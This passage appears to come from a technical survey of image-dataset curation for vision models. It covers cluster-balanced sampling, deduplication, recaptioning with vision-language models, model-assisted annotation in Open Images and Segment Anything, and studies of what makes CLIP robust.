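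To test the selection, Oquab and colleagues trained the same model on LVD-142M, on 142 million random images from the same web source, and on the full ImageNet. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's outputs:

| Test | Random web images | Full ImageNet | LVD-142M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-A, hard photographs | 59.4% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
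| iNaturalist 2021, plant and animal species | 76.4% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Places205, types of scene | 67.2% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

Selection helped greatly with species, even though the species dataset, iNaturalist, was not used to select images. But ImageNet alone, with a tenth as many images, did almost as well as LVD-142M. On scenes, which ImageNet's object classes cover less well, the random images were nearly as good as the selected ones. They were the best of the three for dividing scenes into labelled regions, scoring 48.5 against 47.7 for LVD-142M.

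### Balanced sampling from clusters

In 2024, Vo and colleagues published a method that balances images without using a curated dataset as a guide. It builds on k-means, which sorts vectors into $k$ clusters, each around its own average. Taking equal numbers from every cluster would leave common concepts overrepresented, because k-means creates more clusters where there are more images. For example, if a pool had 1,000 clusters of dog pictures and 10 of lighthouses, equal sampling would give 100 dog pictures for every lighthouse picture.

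Vo and colleagues' method therefore clusters the cluster centres, then repeats this with the new centres. Common subjects count for less at each level. If the 1,010 centres form 20 groups of dogs and 2 of lighthouses, sampling equally from each group gives 10 pictures of dogs for every one of a lighthouse. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) applied the method to 3.2 million pictures of ice crystals, sorting them into 50,000 clusters, then grouping those into 5,000, 1,000 and finally 200. Its vectors came from a model trained on the crystal pictures rather than on ImageNet.

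Sampling starts at the top level and works down. *MarineSet* (2026), which uses the method for underwater sound recordings, gives the rule for how many items to take from each cluster. To select $N$ items from clusters of sizes $s_j$, the program finds the whole number $n$ that minimises

$$\left|N-\sum_j\min(n,s_j)\right|$$

With clusters of 1,000, 300 and 50 images and a target of 450, $n$ is 200, so the program takes 200 images from each of the first two clusters and all 50 from the third.

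Small clusters limit how balanced a large selection can be. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen et al. (2025) found that the smallest clusters of tissue images ran out of images once the selection exceeded 1% of the data. They also found that balancing one level of the cluster hierarchy left another level almost as uneven as possible.

### What DINOv3 combined

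For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's moderation. They grouped the images into five levels of clusters, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top, and sampled 1.689 billion images. They describe the result as balanced coverage of all visual concepts on the web, but the pool contained only what people post publicly on Instagram. They also selected about 10% of the pool, so some small clusters probably ran out of images.

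The team added images retrieved because they resembled those in chosen datasets, as in DINOv2, and some complete datasets, including ImageNet. To compare the methods, they trained a model on each kind of data for a fifth of the usual number of steps. The last column of the table shows how well each model finds other pictures of the same Paris landmark, and the other columns show classification accuracy.

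| Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet, everyday objects | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected images | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Combination | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Retrieval was better for ImageNet and species, and clustering was better for everyday objects and landmarks. The combined dataset was best on all four, but it also included ImageNet itself. In the full training run, one step in ten used only images from the 1,000-class ImageNet. With 4,096 images per step, each of those images appeared about 320 times in the first million steps, while the average image from the rest of the data appeared about twice at most.

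Elaborate selection may matter less for tasks that require detailed output across the whole image. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used a simpler version of DINOv2's retrieval to choose most of its 161 million images and did not balance them by cluster. Its model matched or beat models trained on the DINOv2 and DINOv3 collections at these tasks. The paper attributes this to the training method, not the data.

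### Identical files, near-copies and similar meanings

The simplest deduplication removes identical records, such as the repeated combinations of image address and text that Gadre and colleagues dropped from CommonPool. This takes little compute and never deletes anything unique, but if 500 websites each host their own copy of a photograph, all 500 copies stay.

Finding near-copies requires comparing vectors instead of pixels, as in the later search for CIFAR-10's duplicates. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues found each image's 64 nearest neighbours and linked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.6. They kept one image from each linked group, which removed about 15% of the 1.3 billion images. Links can form chains, so if A is linked to B and B to C, only one of the three stays, even if A and C are clearly different. The DINOv2 experiments compared whole collections, so they don't show how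 much this step alone affected accuracy.

SemDeDup, a method that Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, also removes different images with similar content. They developed it on a filtered subset of 440 million pairs from LAION's data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes Nvidia's models for generating video, used this approach on its training clips. Nvidia grouped the clips' vectors into 10,000 clusters and compared only clips in the same cluster. Keeping only the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates removed about 30% of the training data.

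Clustering makes it practical to search for duplicates. A billion items form about $5\times10^{17}$ pairs. Dividing them into 10,000 equal clusters of 100,000 items and comparing items only within each cluster reduces this to about $5\times10^{13}$ pairs, a ten-thousandth as many. The program misses duplicates that land in different clusters.

Semantic deduplication can also delete images that show different things. Photographs of two different lighthouses at dusk may have very similar vectors, and so may photographs of two beetle species if the model that produced the vectors cannot distinguish them. Deleting one of the beetle photographs could remove the dataset's only example of that species.

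Research on text shows that the similarity cut-off for removing duplicates is hard to choose. *CuraWeb* (2026) found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of web documents, some with as many as 99.96% duplicates, but reports that a fixed cut-off such as 0.95 removes too much near the cut-off. It instead uses a weighted vote for documents with a similarity between 0.90 and 1. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), the right cut-off also depends on the model being trained. More capable language models learn nearly the same thing from two documents that say the same thing in different words, so such pairs harm their training much as exact copies would. If this also holds for images, a large model would need stricter deduplication than a small one.

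### Rare languages and cultures in 100 billion pairs

Collecting more of everything also yields more examples of rare subjects. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing datasets of 10 billion and 100 billion barely filtered pairs. English accounted for 35% of the web pages in their data, Telugu for 0.036% and Maori for 0.001%. The smaller dataset therefore had roughly 3.6 million pairs from Telugu pages, and the larger one had 36 million.

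With the same amount of training, the larger set raised the biggest model's accuracy in finding the right Telugu caption from 26.9% to 34.7%. Average retrieval accuracy rose from 26.3% to 29.1% across seven languages with little online text, and from 56.9% to 58.2% for more common languages. Accuracy for Maori stayed at about 1%, even with roughly a million Maori pairs. More data also did little to improve recognition of household items from poorer homes. The biggest model recognised 34% of items from the poorest homes and 66% from the richest, about the same gap as with 1 billion pairs.

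Showing the rare languages more often worked better than collecting more data. Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven languages to 1% of the training samples and left the other 93% as before. They tested this on a medium-sized model:

| Training data | Seven rare languages | More common languages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs | 22.9% | 53.3% |
| 10 billion pairs, rebalanced | 28.0% | 52.5% |
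| 100 billion pairs | 25.0% | 54.6% |
| 100 billion pairs, rebalanced | 29.9% | 54.3% |

For the rare languages, the rebalanced set of 10 billion pairs gave better results than the original set of 100 billion. But repeating the same pairs has limits. Each Maori pair must have appeared about 1,000 times in the largest rebalanced run, yet the model found the right image for a Maori caption only 3.8% of the time, up from 0.4%.

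Wang and colleagues also measured what filtering does to less common cultures. They trained models on three sets of 5 billion pairs: a random sample of English pairs, English pairs selected with OpenAI's CLIP, and pairs selected by a filter they had trained on their own web data. After 30 billion training samples, the results were:

| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
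| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Recognising landmarks around the world | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Recognising household items from many countries | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Telling where household items were photographed, given ten examples per place | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter gained 0.4 points on ImageNet but lost 10 on identifying where a household item was photographed. The paper's own filter did even worse on that test and on landmarks, but was the best at recognising the items themselves. A filter can therefore remove the visual differences between places while keeping enough examples of stoves and beds to recognise them.

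The CLIP filter's advantage over random English pairs shrank with more training. After 1 billion samples, the filter was ahead by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 4.4 on landmarks. By 30 billion, its lead on ImageNet had almost disappeared and it was 2.2 points behind on landmarks. A team that compared the two only after 1 billion samples would have concluded that the filter helped with both.

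## Labels and captions written by models

Filtering and balancing can only select from existing image-text pairs, so they discard a good image if its text is useless. For example, a clear photograph of a hotel's breakfast room with the alt-text "Book direct and save 10%" fails a CLIP cut-off. Since about 2022, many dataset builders have kept such images and used a model to write new text, a method called recaptioning. The model is usually a multimodal language model, also called a vision-language model. It might caption the hotel photograph "a sunlit dining room with six small tables set for breakfast".

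LAION-COCO was an early large dataset with captions written by a model. The captioning model BLIP described 600 million images from LAION-5B, and CLIP models ranked the captions, according to *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023). Recaptioning has since become common in training image generators, which have to learn what each part of a written request should look like. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists relabelling by vision-language models among the main reasons generators have improved.

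### What generated captions add and lose

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook diagram of a plant. Its web text said only that a typical plant has roots, stems and leaves. Captions from several models added the pink flower, the soil, the printed labels and the magnified root hairs, but they also introduced mistakes. One model reported a label reading "intermodal cell", apparently a garbled "internode". Another wrote that the root hair cell is not the same as the epidermal cell, although root hairs grow from epidermal cells.

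Captions from a single model also tend to have the same length and style. To test how much this matters, Aubin and colleagues trained five image generators on ImageNet's images. Four used captions from one model each, and the fifth used an equal mix of all four. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using features computed by a neural network. If there were only one feature, the distance would be

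$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average, $\sigma$ is its spread, and $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated images. Lower is better. A generator that makes good but nearly identical pictures scores badly because its spread is too small.

An image generator trained on ShareGPT4V's long captions had the best FID, 5.2. Generators trained on captions from each of the other three models scored 7.3 to 7.5, and one trained on a mix from all four scored 8.0. But the generator trained on the mix followed prompts best, while the one trained only on ShareGPT4V's captions did worse on prompts in other styles. The test favoured the mix, because its prompts came equally from the same four models. The test compared the captioning models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on alt-text.

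Alt-text often contains facts that a model can't work out from the pixels. If a model replaces "Fastnet Lighthouse in a winter gale" with "a lighthouse on a rock in rough seas", an image generator can no longer learn from that picture what Fastnet looks like. Conceptual Captions removed such names on purpose, but model-written captions lose them as a side effect.

One remedy is to keep both the original text and the model's caption. Google did this for its image generator *Imagen 3* (2024), and used several models and instructions to vary the wording of the new captions. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) used the new caption with a probability of 0.8 in an experiment on filtering. If the original text was used the rest of the time, a generator trained on an image ten times would receive the original text about twice.

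### MONET: from 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million

MONET is an open dataset for training image generators, released in May 2026. Aubin and colleagues built it from nine existing sources, three of them made up of AI-generated images. The English part of LAION-5B and COYO, another collection from Common Crawl, supplied over 98% of the raw images.

| Stage | Tools and rules | Removed | Images left |
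|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | Nine open sources | – | 2.9 billion |
| First selection | For LAION and COYO, at least 512 by 512 pixels and an aesthetic score of at least 5; for every source, removal of repeated addresses and matching perceptual hashes | About 2.8 billion | 121.1 million |
| Safety | A vetted version of LAION's list; three detectors of sexual content | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
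| Duplicates | Perceptual hashes across sources; a model that recognises edited copies | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Size, source and watermarks | The same size limit for the smaller sources; a list of blocked websites, including stock-photo providers; two watermark detectors | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

The first selection cut LAION and COYO from about 2.85 billion images to 91 million. It ignored how well the text fitted the image, since new captions would replace the text. The aesthetic score is a program's estimate of how attractive a picture looks. A cut-off of 5 probably removes many useful but plain photographs, such as those of a badly lit kitchen or a blocked drain.

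Perceptual hashes miss flipped or cropped copies. Aubin and colleagues looked for these with SSCD, a model trained to recognise edited copies. They compared each image with its 64 nearest neighbours and treated a cosine similarity above 0.75 as a match, keeping the copy with the best resolution and aesthetic score. People checked this threshold by looking at pairs from different ranges of similarity. They found edited copies above it and related but distinct pictures below it, such as different shots from one series.

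The team chose captioning models by comparing candidates on 100 images, partly by asking people to vote for the better caption. They kept four, one for short captions and three for long ones. Ordinary CLIP scores were unreliable for judging the long captions because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words). Scores from a version called LongCLIP matched the votes more closely.

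Building MONET took about 175,000 hours of graphics-chip time, 79% of it for captions. That comes to

$$\frac{0.79\times175{,}000\times3{,}600}{103{,}800{,}000}\approx4.8\ \text{seconds per image}$$

for several captions, some of them a paragraph long. People checked thresholds and compared sample captions, but nobody read most of the text.

Aubin and colleagues also trained one generator on MONET and another on the same number of random images from the raw pool. The generator trained on MONET followed prompts better and had higher CLIP and aesthetic scores. The two datasets differed in both images and captions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the captions helped. The gain in aesthetic score is unsurprising, since MONET's makers had selected images by such a score.

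Stricter filtering does not always help. The MOSS-Image team started with 1.18 billion recaptioned, deduplicated LAION images, then applied a further filter that kept 43% of them. The generator trained on the filtered set did worse than the one trained on the unfiltered set on three of four measures and about the same on the fourth, so the team dropped the filter.

### HunyuanImage 3.0 and the removal of AI-generated images

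Tencent built a much larger collection for its image generator. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting with over 10 billion images and keeping less than 45%. Programs first removed exact copies, broken files, images below 512 pixels, and badly exposed or oversaturated ones. Detectors then looked for watermarks, logos, large amounts of text, collages, borders and AI-generated images. Other models scored clarity and beauty, using criteria that Tencent's artists had written for colour, light and composition. A last search for duplicates removed about 0.5%. The team then added some specialised collections, which brought the total to nearly 5 billion images.

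MONET's makers kept only about 3% of their non-synthetic images, but this figure is hard to compare with Tencent's. Tencent's report doesn't name the sources of the 10 billion images, and a pool with more large, professional photographs would lose fewer of them. The report also gives no counts for most of the stages.

Tencent's captioning model described each image at four lengths and recorded its style, lighting and named things, all in separate fields. During training, a program combined these fields into captions of about 30 to 1,000 words in English or Chinese. To keep names in the captions, Tencent added one program that reads text in the image and another that identifies characters, landmarks, brands and artworks. The captioning model received their findings. A further check compared these findings with the finished caption, and only images that passed went into the training set. The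 check should catch many invented names, but not a wrong identification that the captioning model repeats.

Tencent removed AI-generated images because they distort the natural mix of pictures and make training less stable. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments in which even a small share of them in the training data gave generated pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. According to *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026), hidden flaws in such images may also limit how good a generator can become.

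Tencent used a detector to find AI-generated images, and also removed every image from sources with a high proportion of them, because a detector alone can leave many behind. Suppose, for example, that a website has 800 AI-generated images and 200 photographs, and a detector catches 90% of the AI-generated images but wrongly flags 5% of the photographs. After filtering, 80 AI-generated images and 190 photographs remain, so about 30% of the remaining images are AI-generated. Blocking the whole site removes those 80 images but also discards the 190 photographs.

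Aubin and colleagues, by contrast, added AI-generated images on purpose, and these make up about 13% of MONET. They tested different shares by mixing ImageNet's images with pictures from one generator:

| Share of AI-generated images | FID (lower is better) | Variety of outputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
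| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

FID rose slightly at 10%, but results got much worse only when no real images were left. This conflicts less with the other teams' experience than it seems to, because Aubin and colleagues knew which models made the pictures, wrote the prompts with care and filtered the output, whereas AI-generated images from the web come from unknown and often older models. FID may also not reflect a slightly waxy texture that a person would notice at once.

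### Open Images: a model suggests and people check

People don't check most generated captions individually, but in other projects they accept, reject or correct labels suggested by models. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's Open Images project started with 9.2 million Flickr photographs and 19,794 possible classes, too many classes for a person to remember. Image classifiers trained on JFT, where an estimated 20% of labels are wrong, suggested classes for each photograph, and people answered yes or no to each suggestion. Trained Google staff worked alone on easy classes and in threes on difficult ones such as "ginger beer", while crowd workers voted in groups of seven.

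People checked every label that the classifier gave a test image with confidence above 0.5, and rejected about a third of these labels. The rejections are also useful because they record that an object is absent. But if the classifier never suggested "umbrella" for a photograph, the dataset usually doesn't record whether the photograph contains one.

Open Images also has boxes around objects, and the team tried two ways of making them. In the first, a detector proposed a box and a person accepted or rejected it. The standard was the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

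$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Annotators had to accept a box if its IoU with an imagined perfect box was above 0.7. For example, a box 10 pixels wide passes if it is 1 pixel too far to the right (an IoU of 9/11, or 0.82) but fails if it is 2 pixels off (8/12, or 0.67). After a rejection, the program ruled out similar positions and proposed another box, up to four boxes in all. The team retrained the detector several times on the accepted boxes, and the share of proposals that people accepted rose from 48% to 70%. Each check took 3.5 seconds, and each usable box took 8.5 seconds, including rejected proposals.

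Then the team found that people could draw a box just as fast without a proposal, by clicking on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points, which took 7.4 seconds. The boxes were also more accurate, so the team used this method for the remaining 90%. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) introduced the method and reports that detectors trained on such boxes scored 6 to 8 points higher than detectors trained on boxes that people had only checked.

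### Segment Anything: from assisted clicks to automatic masks

Drawing an object's exact outline, or mask, takes much longer than drawing a box, so a model can save more time. COCO's workers needed about 80 seconds per object. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built a model called SAM that turns a click on an object into a mask, and used it to collect masks in three stages:

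1. **Assisted drawing.** Professional annotators clicked on objects, and SAM drew masks that they could correct with a brush and eraser. The team retrained SAM six times on the results, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. This stage produced 4.3 million masks on 120,000 images.
2. **Filling gaps.** A detector and SAM marked the obvious objects, and annotators added the ones they had missed. These were harder, so the time went back up to 34 seconds per mask. The team retrained SAM five more times and gained 5.9 million masks.
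3. **Automatic masks.** A program placed a grid of 1,024 points on each image, and SAM predicted masks for each point. The program kept masks that SAM was confident about and that barely changed when it adjusted the cut-off between object and background. It then removed duplicates.

The last stage produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million licensed photographs. At 14 seconds per mask, annotators would have needed about 4.3 million hours. The released dataset, SA-1B, contains only these automatic masks, which came from a model trained on the annotators' earlier work. The masks outline objects but have no class names.

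The time SAM saves depends on the image. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports a time saving of 94% for images of coffee leaves, which have sharp edges, but 33% for chest X-rays. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an expert marking avalanches on radar images worked about 60% faster with a version of SAM. The expert marked the same 25 images with and without the model, so familiarity may have affected the times. For video, *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotation time fell from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame when a model carried masks from one frame to the next.

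### SAM 3: models take over the checking

The model in *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) receives a short phrase such as "striped cat" and has to mark every matching object in an image, so its training data needed names as well as masks. One model suggested phrases and another drew masks for them. An annotator then accepted or rejected each mask, and a second annotator checked whether any matching object still lacked one. If so, a third annotator added or corrected masks by hand.

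At first people did all of this, for 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then trained vision-language models on the annotators' answers. These models took over most of the checking, while people concentrated on corrections, which also became training examples for the models. The next two phases added about 142 million pairs, and the team retrained SAM 3 thirteen times along the way.

Many of the phrases named things that were not in the picture but that an earlier SAM 3 had wrongly marked. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, for example, a program might suggest "tabby cat". Absent phrases made up 88.5% of the pairs, and they account for most of the time saved. Carion and colleagues timed four methods on pictures of food and drink, a subject they had kept out of the models' training:

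| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average for this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws all masks | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| A person starts with the model's masks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People do both checks, then correct | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| Models do both checks, people correct | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

Giving people the model's masks saved almost no time by itself. Splitting the work into simple checks helped more, and automating the checks halved the time again. The full system cut the average time by a factor of four, but if half the phrases had been present in the image, it would have cut it only by a factor of two, from about 154 to 79 seconds. In video, checking and correcting the model's masks took 40% longer than drawing masks from scratch, but people found 9% more objects.

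### Whether people correct the model or agree with it

A person who sees a plausible suggestion may accept it without looking for a better answer. ReImageNet's annotators faced this risk because they saw classes suggested by models. Kuznetsova and colleagues measured a related problem while training annotators on boxes whose quality the researchers already knew. In the first round, annotators accepted 15% of boxes that barely touched the object and 5% to 15% of boxes with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6. After three rounds with feedback, they accepted less than 4% of the boxes in that IoU range, while their acceptance of very good boxes rose from 95% to 98%.

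If half of the proposed boxes are good and half are poor, and annotators accept 95% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones, about 9.5% of the accepted boxes are poor. With acceptance rates of 98% and 4%, the share drops to 3.9%. Training annotators clearly helps, but the test had no group that worked without suggestions. Some of the early mistakes may have come from misunderstanding the task.

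The main quality check on SA-1B is weaker evidence than it looks. Professional annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks, and 94% of the masks had an IoU above 90% with the corrected version. "Segment Anything" compares this with an IoU of 85% to 91% between different people's masks in earlier studies. But those people had drawn their masks independently, whereas these annotators started from SAM's. If an annotator left a mask unchanged, whether out of agreement or haste, it counted as a perfect match. Separate ratings are more convincing. People scored masks that SAM had drawn from a single click, and the averages on different datasets were between 7 and 9 out of 10.

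For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues compared the checking models with individual annotators, treating the majority answer of other annotators as correct. The models agreed with the majority on 77.7% of masks, and individual annotators did so on 75%. When judging whether any object was missing, the models agreed with the majority 81.1% of the time and individual annotators 81.8%. The models had learned from the same kind of human answers, so if most annotators tend to accept a certain mistake, the models will probably accept it too and still score well.

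Models also match people more easily at checking than at the whole task. SAM 3 and the checking models together scored 62.3 on a measure that combines recognising whether an object is present with marking it accurately, while people scored 72.8.

Carion and colleagues trained a smaller version of SAM 3 on existing public datasets plus either human-corrected data or data that only models had checked. On ordinary web images, the model scored 40.3 with the human-corrected data and 34.5 with the model-checked data. With only 4% of the human-corrected data, it scored 35.4, although the model-checked sample had over 100 times as many image-phrase pairs as that subset.

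The gap was smaller for the new subject of food and drink. Model-checked data gave slightly lower scores than human-corrected data at first but caught up as the team added more of it. It caught up only when half of the training data came from the earlier human-corrected collection on other subjects. Without that earlier data, the model-checked data stayed further behind, mainly because nobody had added the objects that the models missed.

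## What models gain and lose by training on web pairs

In 2021, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2%, below the 82.9% that Recht and colleagues had measured for an ImageNet-trained model two years earlier. CLIP stood out because it lost less accuracy on images unlike ImageNet's. Most ImageNet-trained models drop by about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's test set, while CLIP dropped by about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

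Other test sets differ from ImageNet more obviously. ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings, and ObjectNet has photographs of objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds. OpenAI reported that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on test sets like these by up to 75%.

CLIP's features were also useful for other tasks. When OpenAI trained simple classifiers on the features of different models, the best CLIP model beat the best public ImageNet model on 20 of 26 datasets. CLIP could also read text in images, unlike ordinary ImageNet models. But it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a test on which people score 99.75%, and it was worse than specialised models at telling apart types of car, aircraft or flower.

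These comparisons don't show what caused the difference in results, because CLIP's training differed in several ways. It used about 300 times as many images as the ImageNet challenge provides, sentences instead of class names, and a different training task, and it took two weeks on 256 graphics chips.

### Measuring robustness against a trend line

A model that is more accurate on ImageNet usually does better on other test sets too, which makes robustness hard to compare. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the new images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first.

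Their solution is to fit a line to the two scores of many ordinary models, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNetV2. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

$$\rho=a_{\text{new}}-\beta(a_{\text{old}})$$

Here $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the model's two accuracies, and $\beta$ gives the new accuracy the line predicts. Before fitting the line, they convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, so it should count for more than going from 50% to 51%.

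Recht and colleagues' simpler line is accurate enough for a rough calculation. It predicts an ImageNetV2 score of $1.11\times76.2-20.2\approx64.4\%$ for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scored about 70%, so its effective robustness was about 6 points.

Before CLIP, almost nothing had moved models far above the line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of them designed to be robust, and found that only more diverse training data helped with several kinds of natural change. Even that didn't help reliably, since some networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line, but one trained on JFT-300M was 0.2 points below it.

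A model can also rise above the line while getting worse at both tests. Networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test with video frames, but where a direct comparison was possible, this training had lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points.

### Whether the text or the images made CLIP robust

Fang, Ilharco and others tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from text, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive training task.

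Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same trend line.

To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on these texts and an ordinary classifier on the class labels of the same images. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

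The experiment also found that training on clean labels gave higher accuracy on ImageNet than training on Flickr text. The classifier reached 48.7%, and a CLIP model trained on sentences made from the labels, such as "a photo of a duck", reached 50.5%. The model trained on Flickr text reached only 31.5%, although 94% of the texts contained the class name. The rest of the Flickr text apparently interfered with learning what the test measured.

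Next, they removed most of the text from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without any text, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million whose title or description named exactly one class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on all the images and text, which scored 37.9%. Changing the prompts made no real difference, and contrastive training on ImageNet's own images gave little or no robustness.

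Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Text helps indirectly, because it lets builders use varied images without having people label them. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on six web collections were robust, but one trained on ImageNet images with their Flickr text was not.

### Different web sources help with different images

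Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the web images matters. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six web sources by training CLIP models on up to 15 million pairs from each. Pairs from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and pairs from the discussion site Reddit gave the most robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same trend line.

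A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the trend lines for the two sources, so mixing them did not combine their strengths. Training on all 30 million pairs kept the model on the same intermediate line. Adding pairs can still raise accuracy by moving a model further along its line, but adding a source with few drawings could make the model less robust to sketches.

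Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to estimate how robust a mixture of data sources will make a model before training on it. They averaged the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, and the result fell on the same line as a single model trained on both.

Much of the difference on sketches and art comes from having seen drawings in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train programs to sort the rest of the dataset. Set to 98% precision, the programs classified at least 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION-400M, or about 16 million images, as renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

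They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the program had classified as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on the usual mix, so the usual models had partly learned to recognise drawings from other drawings. An earlier study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), had removed the training images most similar to the test images and found no significant loss. But by Mayilvahanan and colleagues' count, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model could still learn to recognise sketches from millions of others, even without close copies of the test images.

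This is still useful to anyone who needs a model that recognises drawings, but it makes CLIP's scores on sketches weak evidence that the model can handle a style it has never seen. Drawings in the training data also cannot explain the smaller drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs.

### Whether ImageNet is a fair reference

The trend line may favour CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on Flickr pairs, using ImageNetV2 as the new test. The Flickr models seemed more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was accuracy on held-out Flickr images.

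A model usually scores lower on a reference test that doesn't resemble its training data. The line then predicts too low a score for that model on the new test. Shi and colleagues therefore predict the new score from both references at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. On CIFAR-10.2, another remake of CIFAR-10's test set, ImageNet-trained models scored 3.9 points above the line when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but 0.6 points above the plane. The advantage of CLIP-like models also shrank with two references.

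An OpenAI experiment supports this explanation. Training a simple classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other test sets. OpenAI compared ImageNet-trained models to a student who has studied only past exam questions. On this view, part of the "robustness gap" exists because those models' ImageNet scores overstate how well they recognise objects elsewhere.

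### LAIONet: choosing ImageNet's images by text alone

If the choice of images matters so much, ImageNet's selection process may have made its images too uniform. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested this by building a new version from LAION-400M without asking people to look at the images:

1. They searched for texts containing one of the synonyms in an ImageNet synset, which left 21 million pairs.
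2. They used CLIP's text encoder to compare each text with the synset's name and definition, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. This removes most sports shoes from the "cougar" class, for which "puma" is a synonym.
3. They dropped pairs that matched several classes, images tagged as unsafe, and images with the class name written in them.

The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on it than on ImageNet, and most of the highly accurate ones lost at least 10. The drop was 10 to 15 points when Shirali and Hardt used a different language model to compare the texts, and 7 to 10 points for well-performing models when they kept only the 50 best-matching texts per class.

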